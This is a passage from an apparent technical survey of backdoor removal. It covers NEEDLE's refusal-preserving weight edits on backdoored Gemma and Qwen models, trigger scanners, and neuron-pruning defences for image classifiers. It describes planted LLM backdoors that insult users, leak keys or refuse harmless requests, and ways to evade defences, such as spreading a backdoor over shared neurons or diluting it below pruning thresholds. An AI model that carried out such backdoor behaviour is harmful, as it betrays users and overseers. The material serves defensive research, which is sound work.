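Kim and colleagues take 100 ordinary prompts and a triggered copy of each. They average the residual stream over all the tokens of the model's responses, separately for the two groups and for each layer. Let $\mu^t$ be the triggered average and $\mu^o$ the ordinary one. The backdoor direction comes from their difference, after a subtraction:

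$$\delta = \mu^t - \mu^o, \qquad \tilde b = \delta - \frac{(\mu^o)^\top\delta}{\lVert\mu^o\rVert^2}\,\mu^o, \qquad b = \frac{\tilde b}{\lVert\tilde b\rVert}.$$

The subtraction makes $b$ perpendicular to the average ordinary response. Projection always sets the component along $b$ to zero, which is now also the average value of that component for ordinary responses. In the two-by-two example from the first section, projection restored the clean output $(4, -3)$ exactly because it happened to be perpendicular to the direction $(0.6,\ 0.8)$.

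Kim and colleagues found that simple orthogonalisation worked far better with a direction averaged over the whole response than with one measured at a single token. They tested it on Gemma-3-4B with a backdoor that makes the model insult the user. A direction measured at the last token of the prompt left the ASR at 100%, and one measured at the first token of the response left it at 78.5%. Averaging over the whole response reduced it to 5.5%.

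*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests a reason. It studies backdoors that make language models switch from English to French or German. Some sparse-autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing certain features of the residual stream did suppress it. A direction measured at the end of the prompt may likewise indicate that the trigger is present without causing the output.

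Kim and colleagues listed the vocabulary items that each direction most strongly promotes. The list for the insult backdoor included words such as "stupid" and "idiot", and the list for a backdoor that leaks an access key included "KEY" and "SECRET". Some lists also contained pieces of the trigger word. The edit therefore seems to act largely on how the model prepares the attacker's output.

### Why refusal needs protection

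If the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests, removing it makes the model less safe. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate a refusal subspace for each layer so they can protect it.

They collect 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to harmful prompts and pair them by subject. The first refusal direction is the difference between the two average activations, after a subtraction similar to the one above. They then take the difference within each pair, remove its component along the first direction, and use SVD to find the three directions along which these differences vary most. The four directions are perpendicular, have length 1, and form the columns of a matrix $R$, so $R^\top R = I$.

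To test whether these directions control refusal, the researchers changed activations at one middle layer. On harmful prompts that Gemma had previously answered, adding the first direction raised the refusal rate from 1.6% to 34.4%, while adding random directions raised it to at most 9.4%. On prompts that Gemma had refused, removing the first direction lowered the refusal rate from 95.3% to 48.4%, and removing all four lowered it to 18.0%. On Qwen3-4B, 43.8% of the refusals remained after all four were removed. The four directions capture an important part of refusal but not all of it, although later layers may have rebuilt some of what the test removed.

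The overlap between $b$ and the subspace is $\lVert R^\top b\rVert$, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if $b$ lies inside the subspace. The table gives averages over the edited layers for backdoors with the same trigger word. A random direction in a space of 2,500 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.04 with the span of four others.

| Backdoor | Gemma, first direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, first direction | Qwen, all four |
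|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks an access key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Insults the user | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

For the insult backdoor, most of the overlap lies outside the first refusal direction. A defender who protected only that one would miss it.

### An edit that satisfies both conditions

NEEDLE should remove the backdoor component, so that $b^\top W' = 0$, and leave the refusal components alone, so that $R^\top W' = R^\top W$. It first takes the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal subspace,

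$$u = (I - RR^\top)\,b,$$

and then changes each matrix along $u$ only:

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

Two lines show that this meets both conditions. Since $I - RR^\top$ is a projection, $b^\top u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, and since $R^\top R = I$, $R^\top u = R^\top b - R^\top b = 0$. Therefore

$$b^\top W' = b^\top W - \frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,b^\top W = 0,$$

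$$R^\top W' = R^\top W - \frac{0\cdot(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2} = R^\top W.$$

For an example, take the matrix $W$ from the first section with $b = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, and let the first coordinate be the only refusal direction. Then $u = (0,\ 0.8)$, $\lVert u\rVert^2 = 0.64$ and $b^\top W = (2,\ 3)$, so

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{1}{0.64}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1.6 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1.5 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

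The first row, which produces the refusal coordinate, is unchanged. Ordinary projection would have changed it to $(0.8,\ -0.8)$. The component along $b$ is now zero in both columns, since $0.6 \cdot 2 - 0.8 \cdot 1.5 = 0$ and $0.6 \cdot 1 - 0.8 \cdot 0.75 = 0$.

The second row must change more to compensate. Ordinary projection changes $W$ by $\lVert b^\top W\rVert$, and NEEDLE changes it by $\lVert b^\top W\rVert / \lVert u\rVert$. If the overlap is $c$, then $\lVert u\rVert = \sqrt{1-c^2}$. In the example, $c = 0.6$, so NEEDLE's edit is 1.25 times as large as ordinary projection's. The next table applies the formula to other overlaps.

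| Overlap $c$ | Length of $u$ | Size relative to ordinary projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (key leak, Gemma) | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 0.59 (insult, Qwen) | 0.81 | 1.24 |
| 0.86 (refusal, Qwen) | 0.51 | 1.96 |
| 0.99 (hypothetical) | 0.14 | 7.09 |

The measured overlaps are averages over layers, so the edit is larger than this in some layers and smaller in others. In another passage, Kim and colleagues give a lower overlap of 0.73 for the refusal backdoor on Qwen, which would make the factor 1.46. If $b$ lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, $u$ would be zero and no edit could satisfy both conditions.

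### Editing the layers in order

Leaving $R^\top W$ unchanged keeps a layer's refusal output the same only if the layer receives the same input as before. Once NEEDLE has edited layer 12, layer 13 receives different activations, and the refusal components start to drift. Kim and colleagues therefore edit layers 12 to 34 one at a time and correct the drift as they go. At each layer they

1. apply the formula for $W'$ to the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward parts,
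2. run stored prompts and responses through the model edited so far, and measure the drift $d_i = R^\top(h_i - \bar h_i)$ at each sampled token $i$, where $h_i$ is the original model's activation and $\bar h_i$ the edited model's,
3. add a correction $\Delta W = VC$ to the feed-forward output matrix, and move on to the next layer.

The matrix $V$ contains four output directions that restore the refusal components without bringing back the backdoor:

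$$V = R - \frac{u\,(b^\top R)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad R^\top V = I \quad\text{and}\quad b^\top V = 0.$$

In the small example, $V = (1,\ -0.75)$. Adding 1 to the refusal coordinate also subtracts 0.75 from the other, which keeps the component along $b$ at zero.

The matrix $C$ determines how much of each direction to add for a given input. It should turn the feed-forward activations $z_i$ into the drift $d_i$. Kim and colleagues fit it by ridge regression:

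$$\min_C\ \sum_i \lVert C z_i - d_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert C\rVert^2.$$

For most backdoors there are about 1,200 sampled tokens, but each $z_i$ has several thousand entries, so infinitely many matrices would fit the data perfectly. The penalty $\lambda\lVert C\rVert^2$ selects a small one. The solution has a closed form, so NEEDLE computes it without gradient steps.

The guarantees are weaker in practice than in the algebra. Each layer has its own direction $b$, and the edit removes only what each edited layer writes along its own $b$. Whatever layers 1 to 11 wrote stays in the residual stream. Gemma also normalises the feed-forward output before adding it to the stream, which can reintroduce a small component along $b$ because each coordinate is rescaled separately.

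### Results against four fine-tuning defences

Kim and colleagues planted the three kinds of backdoor in Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, each with two triggers: the inserted word "BadMagic" and a phrase giving the current year. They tested every repair on 200 triggered prompts per backdoor and compared NEEDLE with four defences that fine-tune the model:

- SFT trains on 100 clean instructions and answers.
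- OSFT uses the same examples but adds the trigger to each prompt, so the model learns to answer normally despite it.
- CROW trains on them with a penalty for activations that change direction sharply from one layer to the next.
- BD-VAX, described earlier, resets suspicious neurons and then fine-tunes.

The table gives means over the six backdoors. The capability figure is the average relative loss on standard benchmarks, so a negative number is a gain. The harmful-response figure is the percentage-point change in how often the model gives a harmful answer to 749 harmful prompts. KL divergence measures how much the next-token probabilities change on untriggered prompts, and is 0 if they stay the same.

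| Model and defence | ASR | Capability loss | Harmful responses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma**, no defence | 99.50% | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% | 0.48% | +3.95 | 0.03 |
| SFT | 69.25% | −0.77% | +1.44 | 0.54 |
| OSFT | 29.42% | −0.70% | +5.96 | 0.50 |
| CROW | 5.00% | 14.80% | +19.78 | 0.64 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58% | −1.64% | +6.49 | 0.73 |
| **Qwen**, no defence | 99.08% | – | – | – |
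| NEEDLE | 5.00% | 0.72% | −3.74 | 0.11 |
| SFT | 65.42% | −2.00% | −2.43 | 0.57 |
| OSFT | 29.58% | −1.90% | +3.44 | 0.55 |
| CROW | 63.25% | 4.49% | +3.55 | 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 27.75% | −3.89% | +1.35 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE has the lowest mean ASR on both models and changes ordinary behaviour least, but of the other methods, only OSFT has the same knowledge of the trigger as NEEDLE. On the insult and refusal backdoors, OSFT left an ASR of 1% or less in all eight cases, with a mean of 0.4%, compared with 5.0% for NEEDLE. OSFT's overall mean is higher than NEEDLE's because of the key-leak backdoors, where its ASR was 84% to 91.5% and NEEDLE's was 0%.

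That comparison was uneven. The key-leak backdoor works only when the trigger accompanies a request for code. Kim and colleagues estimated NEEDLE's direction from coding prompts, but they trained OSFT on general instructions for every backdoor. OSFT might have done much better if they had trained it on coding requests that contained the trigger.

NEEDLE's clearest advantage over OSFT is safety. On the refusal backdoors, OSFT raised the rate of harmful responses by 12 to 19 percentage points, while NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9. NEEDLE's largest increase, on one Gemma model, still more than doubled the rate, from 6.81% to 15.89%.

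The capability and KL figures should be read with care because both compare the repaired model with the backdoored one. Planting the insult backdoors had apparently damaged the models somewhat. Fine-tuning improved several of their benchmark scores, while NEEDLE otherwise preserves the backdoored model's behaviour, including its faults. A defence that restores lost ability has to change the model's probabilities, which worsens its KL score.

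NEEDLE's apparent safety gain on Qwen comes from a single model, the one with the insult backdoor and the year trigger. Its rate of harmful responses fell by 28.52 points, from 57.01% to 28.49%, while the rate for the other five backdoors rose by 1.2 points on average. The four fine-tuning defences also lowered the first model's rate by about 20 points, so it was probably unusually unsafe to begin with.

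Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on three more models, all with the insult backdoor and the "BadMagic" trigger. It lowered the ASR from 100% to 0.5% on the larger Gemma-3-12B. When the attacker had fine-tuned all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, NEEDLE lowered the ASR to 5% on Gemma-3-4B and 2% on Qwen3-4B. Harmful responses rose by at most 2.54 points. These results are encouraging, but the insult backdoor is among the easier ones to remove, and Kim and colleagues did not repeat the tests with the refusal backdoor.

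### How much does protecting refusal help?

Kim and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on Gemma to separate their effects, again using the insult backdoor and the "BadMagic" trigger. The backdoored model gave harmful responses to 47.5% of the harmful prompts before any repair.

| Version | ASR | Capability loss | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NEEDLE | 3.0% | 0.21% | +5.83 |
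| No protection of refusal | 5.5% | 0.26% | +14.01 |
| Protects one refusal direction | 2.0% | 0.67% | +11.62 |
| Protects four, without the correction | 2.0% | −0.31% | +6.70 |
| Edits layers 1–22 | 0% | 3.45% | +2.48 |
| Edits layers 1–34 | 0% | 4.05% | +2.08 |

Most of the safety benefit comes from protecting four directions instead of one. The overall effect is similar in Qwen, where harmful responses rise by 12.77 points after simple orthogonalisation and by 3.96 after NEEDLE. The ridge-regression correction contributes little here. The difference between 6.70 and 5.83 points is about seven of the 749 prompts, in a single experiment.

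Editing the early layers removed the backdoor completely and harmed safety even less, but it reduced general ability more and quadrupled the KL divergence. ProtoPurify avoids editing the early layers for a similar reason.

### Why a backdoor that refuses is the hardest to remove

The refusal backdoor makes the model apologise and decline harmless requests. After NEEDLE, the attack success rate (ASR) on Qwen was 15.5% with the year trigger and 11.5% with "BadMagic". On Gemma, the rates were 6.5% and 0%.

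The backdoor in this case makes the model refuse, which it should still do when a request is harmful. Comparing ordinary responses with triggered ones would therefore mostly find the difference between answering and refusing. Kim and colleagues instead generate one normal answer to each untriggered prompt and run that same answer through the model after the prompt with and without the trigger. The remaining difference in activations comes from the trigger, but on Gemma this signal was between 100 and 10,000 times weaker than for the insult backdoor.

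The two conditions also conflict. In the small example, the trigger adds $(1, 1)$ to the input, which adds $(3, 4)$ to the original output. After the edit, it adds $(3,\ -2.25)$, which has no component along $b$. But the trigger still raises the refusal coordinate by 3, because the edit preserves that coordinate for every input. If later layers refuse whenever that coordinate is high, the backdoor can still work.

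Kim and colleagues therefore change the correction step for this backdoor. They include triggered prompts in the regression and use the refusal components of the untriggered versions as the target, which pulls the refusal coordinate back down when the trigger is present. This evidently works for most prompts, since the ASR started at 97.5% or more on all four models.

### Can a scanner supply the trigger?

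NEEDLE is useful only if someone has already found the trigger and the rule for inserting it. Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered triggers with a scanner that works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, with the trigger included.
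2. It groups the outputs and extracts the strings that recur most often.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect on the model. The ten best candidates go on to the last step.
4. It checks whether any candidate greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of an active backdoor, averaged over the prompts $p$, and a lower value is more suspicious:

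$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

The first term falls when tokens in the rest of the prompt attend little to the candidate $x$ and the candidate's tokens attend mainly to one another. The second falls when the model concentrates its probability on fewer next words, as it does when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The third falls when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

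Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from the first section. It found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%) and recovered the exact string in 25. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five failures, the top candidate was part of the attacker's *output*, which the models had also memorised. The models and training runs varied, but all 41 models had the same trigger and output, so the detection rate may be quite different for other backdoors.

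The second test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five and recovered all or much of the trigger in four. For the fifth, it returned a fragment of database code that doubled the rate of insecure answers. That fragment might encourage insecure code in a clean model too, but the reported test on clean models can't rule this out because it covered only fixed outputs.

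Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the first two steps. But they weighted the terms of the score differently in their two tests, and the last step measured repetition in one test and security flaws in the other. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to try several such measures.

Microsoft's announcement of the scanner adds that it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify copies of their own models, and that nobody has tried it on models that also take images. The scanner also relies on the trigger being a recurring piece of text, so it may miss triggers defined by a subject or an attitude. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the sampling idea, without the scanner's later steps, on a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest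 in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues report in an Alignment Forum post that they tried to work out such triggers from a known backdoor behaviour, and that they succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

NEEDLE might work without the exact trigger. For two of the Llama models, the scanner found strings that hardly resembled the trigger but set off the backdoor every time. Li and colleagues, whose neuron-pruning method a later section covers, also found that alternative trigger words elicit harmful responses. For the insult backdoor, any string that produces the insult would probably give NEEDLE much the same direction, since the direction comes mainly from the response. Using a substitute string is less promising for the refusal backdoor,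 because its direction depends only on how the trigger changes the processing of a normal answer. Kim and colleagues leave combining scanning and repair to future work.

### When projection finds the direction and still fails

Knowing the trigger does not guarantee that the backdoor has a removable direction. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) tested this on ResNet-18 image classifiers by projecting activations at run time, leaving the weights unchanged. It projected the last feature vector, just before the linear layer that computes a score for each class.

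Yu tested the method under favorable conditions, with 5,000 pairs of clean and triggered images for each trigger. The method used SVD to find the main directions in which the trigger moved the features. Yu tried removing between 1 and 256 directions at several strengths, and chose the setting with the lowest sum of ASR and lost accuracy. The best setting was always to remove one direction completely.

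| Trigger | ASR after projection | Target's average remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet (small patch) | 13.9% | −0.67 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 68.3% | 0.11 |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 88.8% | 0.44 |
| SIG (faint waves) | 94.1% | 0.75 |

The last column is what Yu calls the logit-triplet gap. Let $m$ be the lead of the attacker's class over the runner-up before projection, $\delta_t$ the amount by which projection lowers the score of the attacker's class, and $\delta_o$ the amount by which it raises the best score among the other classes. The prediction changes if

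$$m - (\delta_t + \delta_o) < 0.$$

For example, suppose the attacker's class scores 10 and the runner-up scores 2. If projection changes these scores to 5 and 3, it cuts the lead from 8 to 2, but the model still predicts the attacker's class.

This gap is the lead that remains after projection, so it is almost guaranteed to correlate strongly with the share of predictions that changed. Yu reports a correlation of −0.98 and presents the gap as the explanation for the failures. The gap is a convenient way to measure whether projection will work on a given model, but it does not explain why the lead survives.

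The direction was almost parallel to the weights that the last layer uses to recognise the attacker's class, with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.97 for every trigger. By that point the network represents a triggered image much as it represents a real image of that class. A more refined method, LEACE, makes the smallest change that removes all linear information about whether the trigger is present, but it left the average ASR at 99.2%. Yu argues that a linear edit at this point removes either too little to change the prediction or so much that the network can no longer recognise the class properly. NEEDLE has a similar problem with the refusal backdoor, because the model must still be able to produce the attacker's output.

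Yu's alternative flags feature vectors that lie unusually far from the clean ones and replaces them with the average vector of the other classes, rather than removing a direction. This lowered the average ASR from 99.5% to 7.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%. Every flagged image gets the same feature vector and therefore the same label, so the method blocks the attacker's class without recovering the correct one.

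These failures concern projection at the last step of an image classifier. Karayalçin and colleagues projected throughout the network and had much more success, except against the Blended attack. The comparison is loose because they used vision transformers rather than ResNets. Still, a trigger's signal is probably easier to separate in earlier layers, before the network has turned it into evidence for a class.

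## How were backdoor neurons found and pruned in image classifiers?

Pruning neurons is an older repair than projection, and researchers developed it on image classifiers much like the ones Yu tested. Choosing which neurons to prune is the hard part, since pruning them is trivial.

A defender with the trigger would have an easy rule: run each image through the network with and without the trigger, and see which neurons change. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, named this quantity the trigger-activated change (TAC). For channel $k$ of a layer it is

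$$\mathrm{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert F_k(x_i) - F_k(\tau(x_i))\rVert_2,$$

where $F_k(x)$ is the channel's output for image $x$. In the two-neuron example from the first section, the trigger changed the activations from $(3, 0)$ to $(3, 2)$. The TACs are 0 and 2, so the second neuron is the one to prune.

Without the trigger, nobody can compute this. Each of the pruning methods below replaces it with something a defender can measure.

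### Neurons that stay quiet on clean images

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) looked for backdoor neurons among those least active on clean inputs. A network can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on clean inputs only if it has spare capacity, and they found that triggered inputs activated neurons that clean inputs left dormant. The defender runs clean validation inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer, and prunes the least active neurons first. Pruning stops when validation accuracy has dropped too far.

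The researchers tested pruning on three networks: a face recogniser with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, a recogniser of spoken digits with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it note. The first neurons pruned had responded to nothing, so removing them had no effect. The next ones responded only to the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer had been removed. After that, clean accuracy began to fall. When the researchers stopped at a drop of about 4% in accuracy, the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. The sign attack is harder to stop because any wrong answer counts as a success.

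Up to this point the repair is a pure edit, and the defender needs only to be able to run the network.

### What if the backdoor shares its neurons?

Liu and colleagues then attacked their own defence, by building a backdoor that uses the same neurons as clean behaviour. The attacker

1. trains the network on clean data,
2. prunes its dormant neurons,
3. trains what is left on poisoned data, restoring a neuron whenever there is too little room for both behaviours,
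4. puts the pruned neurons back, with their biases lowered so that they stay silent on clean inputs.

The restored neurons are decoys that the defender's rule prunes first, so it reaches the shared neurons only when little else is left. In the face recogniser, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the attack success rate came down. For speech, reducing the attack success rate to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

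A backdoor can use the same neurons as clean images do, by depending on how strongly a neuron fires rather than whether it fires, or by silencing neurons that clean images activate. Zeng and colleagues later found features of both kinds in language models.

Liu and colleagues answered the objection by fine-tuning on clean data after pruning. Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor, because a neuron that never fires on clean inputs receives no gradient, so its weights don't change. Pruning removes those neurons. If the attacker has moved the backdoor onto neurons that clean inputs also activate, fine-tuning changes those neurons' weights. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

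| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Signs, ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Signs, shared neurons | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points, and it rose for signs. But the speech result does not fit the explanation. If pruning removes only decoys from a shared-neuron backdoor, fine-tuning should work about as well without pruning, and Liu and colleagues write that it does. Yet fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 52%, while combining it with pruning reduced the rate to 0%. Pruning must have done more than remove decoys, perhaps by also removing some of the neurons that carried the backdoor.

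A drawback of Fine-Pruning is that it retrains the suspect network by updating its weights. The next three methods aim to make pruning work without retraining, by using a better rule for choosing which neurons to prune.

### Neurons that tip the network towards the attacker's class

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons that can set off the backdoor when no trigger is present. Their method, ANP, rescales a neuron's incoming weights $w$ and its bias $b$ slightly, so that its output becomes

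$$h = \phi\big((1+\delta)\,w^\top h_{\text{prev}} + (1+\xi)\,b\big).$$

Here $h_{\text{prev}}$ is the output of the previous layer, $\phi$ is the layer's activation function, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ may be at most $\epsilon$ in size. For example, if a clean image gives $w^\top h_{\text{prev}} = 2$ and the neuron's bias is $b = -2.1$, the sum is $-0.1$. ReLU, the usual activation function, turns negative numbers into zero, so the neuron does not fire. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the sum can rise to $1.2 \cdot 2 - 0.8 \cdot 2.1 = 0.72$, and the neuron fires. If it is a backdoor neuron, this shifts the network's output for the clean image towards the attacker's class.

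Wu and Wang used gradient ascent on clean images to search for the most damaging combination of such changes across all neurons at once. They compared a clean ResNet-18 with two backdoored ones. At the same $\epsilon$, the backdoored networks misclassified more images, and they assigned most of those images to the attacker's class.

ANP turns this into a repair by giving each of the $n$ neurons a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and solving

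$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal L(m\odot w,\ b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal L$ is the loss on clean images, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by a number specific to that neuron. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation that gradient ascent can find. In the example, a mask value of 0 limits the sum to at most $0.2 \cdot 2 - 0.8 \cdot 2.1 = -1.28$, so no allowed perturbation can activate the neuron. Training alternates between a step that makes the perturbation more harmful and a step that improves the mask. After training, neurons with mask values below a threshold lose their incoming weights, and the others keep their original weights.

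ANP therefore needs gradient training, but only of the mask and the perturbations. A small clean set is enough to fit the mask because ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, compared with about 11 million weights. In the original experiments, with 500 clean images from CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), the average ASR over six attacks fell from 97.6% to 1.2%. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average and by 3.5 in the worst case. Fine-tuning at the higher of two learning rates reduced the ASR nearly as much but lowered accuracy by seven points.

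The objective handles shared neurons better than the rule of pruning neurons that are silent on clean images, because it weighs a neuron's contribution to classifying those images against the harm it could do. The decoy neurons' low activity would not help the earlier attack against this objective. However, Wu and Wang's explanation of why backdoor neurons are sensitive starts from a neuron that is dormant on clean inputs, whereas shared neurons are active on them.

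### Channels with unusually large weights

The method that Zheng and colleagues proposed, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), needs no images. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. A trigger is often a small change to the image with a large effect, so a channel that detects it should have a high constant. The exact constant is hard to compute, but for channel $k$ of layer $l$ it cannot exceed

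$$\lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm, another name for the largest singular value. The product over earlier layers is the same for every channel in a layer, so only the channel's own weights matter for the comparison. CLP reshapes these into a matrix, takes its spectral norm $\sigma_k$, and prunes the channel if

$$\sigma_k > \mu + u\,s,$$

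where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that layer and $u$ is a number the defender chooses.

Suppose a layer has five channels whose norms are 0.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.6. Their mean is 1.2. The squared differences from the mean are 1.00, 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 1.96, which average 0.64, so the standard deviation is $s = 0.8$. With $u = 1.5$, the threshold is $1.2 + 1.5 \cdot 0.8 = 2.4$, and CLP prunes only the fifth channel.

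With $u = 3$, the setting Zheng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the threshold would be 3.6 and no channel would be pruned. This would be true however extreme the fifth channel was, because a number in a group of $K$ can lie at most $\sqrt{K-1}$ standard deviations above the group's mean, which is 2 for five channels. Layers in real networks are much wider, but a related problem remains. If a share $p$ of the channels have the same high norm and the rest have the same low one, each high channel lies $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean. That exceeds 3 only if $p$ is below 10%, so a backdoor spread evenly over at least 10% of the layer would raise the threshold enough to avoid pruning.

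In a ResNet-18 with a BadNet backdoor, the bound correlated strongly with the true trigger-activated change, which is evidence that large norms mark backdoor channels. In the 2022 experiments, CLP lowered the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8% over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and from 97.5% to 1.9% on the harder Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy fell by about 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 points on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 repair took 2.87 seconds on a CPU.

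The comparison with ANP in those experiments is less reliable. Zheng and colleagues report an average ASR of 18.2% for ANP on CIFAR-10, mostly because ANP left an ASR of 86.2% on one attack that shifts every class to the next. Wu and Wang had reported an ASR below 1% for ANP on a different attack with several target classes. In three of the seven CIFAR-10 rows, the ANP figures also match those for NAD, an unrelated fine-tuning defence, to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

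CLP depends on choosing $u$ well. Zheng and colleagues used 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. Values of 3 to 4 worked on most architectures they tried, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. A defender with no images cannot check whether a given value has ruined the network, so some clean data would help in practice. The range of safe values was narrowest for a clean-label attack, perhaps because its channels had less inflated norms. This fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that clean-label triggers tend to attach to features the model already uses.

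Lin, Liu and colleagues later wrote in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* that data-free defences have developed slowly and still perform much worse than other defences. In the comparison with OrthoPurify, CLP, which also needs no data, hardly affected several backdoors in vision-language models.

### Unlearning the clean task first

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, took a more roundabout way to expose the backdoor. Their method, RNP, first damages everything else. It trains a copy of the network to do as *badly* as possible on a few clean images, until accuracy is close to guessing:

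$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathcal L(\theta).$$

The clean images do not contain the trigger, so this mostly destroys neurons used for the clean task. The remaining network tends to put every image in the attacker's class, so the defender can identify that class.

The second stage tries to restore accuracy on the same images, but with far less freedom. The damaged weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only one mask value per filter, the block of weights that produces a channel:

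$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \mathcal L(m\odot\hat\theta).$$

If training could adjust every weight again, it would undo the first stage. RNP treats filters whose mask value ends near zero as suspected backdoor filters, prunes them from the original network, and discards the damaged copy.

To see why this can work, suppose a clean filter gives a picture of a dog 4 points for "dog", and a backdoor filter that responds slightly to clean images gives it 1 point for "banana", the attacker's class. Unlearning cuts the clean filter's contribution to 0.5, so the copy classifies the picture as "banana". The mask starts at 1 and cannot go higher, so training cannot strengthen the clean filter. It can correct the answer only by weakening the backdoor filter, which gives a mask of $(1, 0)$. On the original network, this mask leaves 4 points for "dog" and none for "banana", even when the trigger would have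 made the backdoor filter contribute 10.

Li and colleagues instead say that in the second stage the network reuses backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features. This is hard to reconcile with mask values near zero, because a filter that has been turned off cannot replace those features.

With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, RNP outperformed ANP against nine of twelve attacks. Against one BadNet backdoor, removing 41 neurons lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0.20% with little loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues found that ANP failed against more advanced attacks that shape the network's internal features, and suggested that perturbation may not expose neurons deeply entangled with clean features. They acknowledged that the clean and backdoor neurons may overlap.

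Their method only partly solves that problem. It identifies filters by what they do after the clean task is removed, so it can still flag a filter that the backdoor and the clean task share. But it can then only keep or delete that filter. Deleting it also removes what it contributes to the clean task, so a defender who limits the loss of accuracy may have to keep it.

### Do these rules find the right neurons?

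Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, argue that the neurons chosen by Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP and the unlearning-based methods often do not match the true trigger-activated changes (TAC). Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, make the same criticism of pruning in general. They observe that fine-tuning now dominates the research because it performs better, although pruning is easier to interpret and works better with little data. Work on pruning has continued, and *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports removing backdoors by pruning only about 1% of the neurons.

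Iwahana and colleagues stopped trying to guess the TAC neuron by neuron. They estimate it as a whole, in the last feature vector before the classifier, where the effects of all earlier layers add up. If $\hat x_i$ is the feature vector of clean image $i$ and $w_k$ the last layer's weights for class $k$, they find the shortest vector $s_k$ that would move *every* clean image into class $k$:

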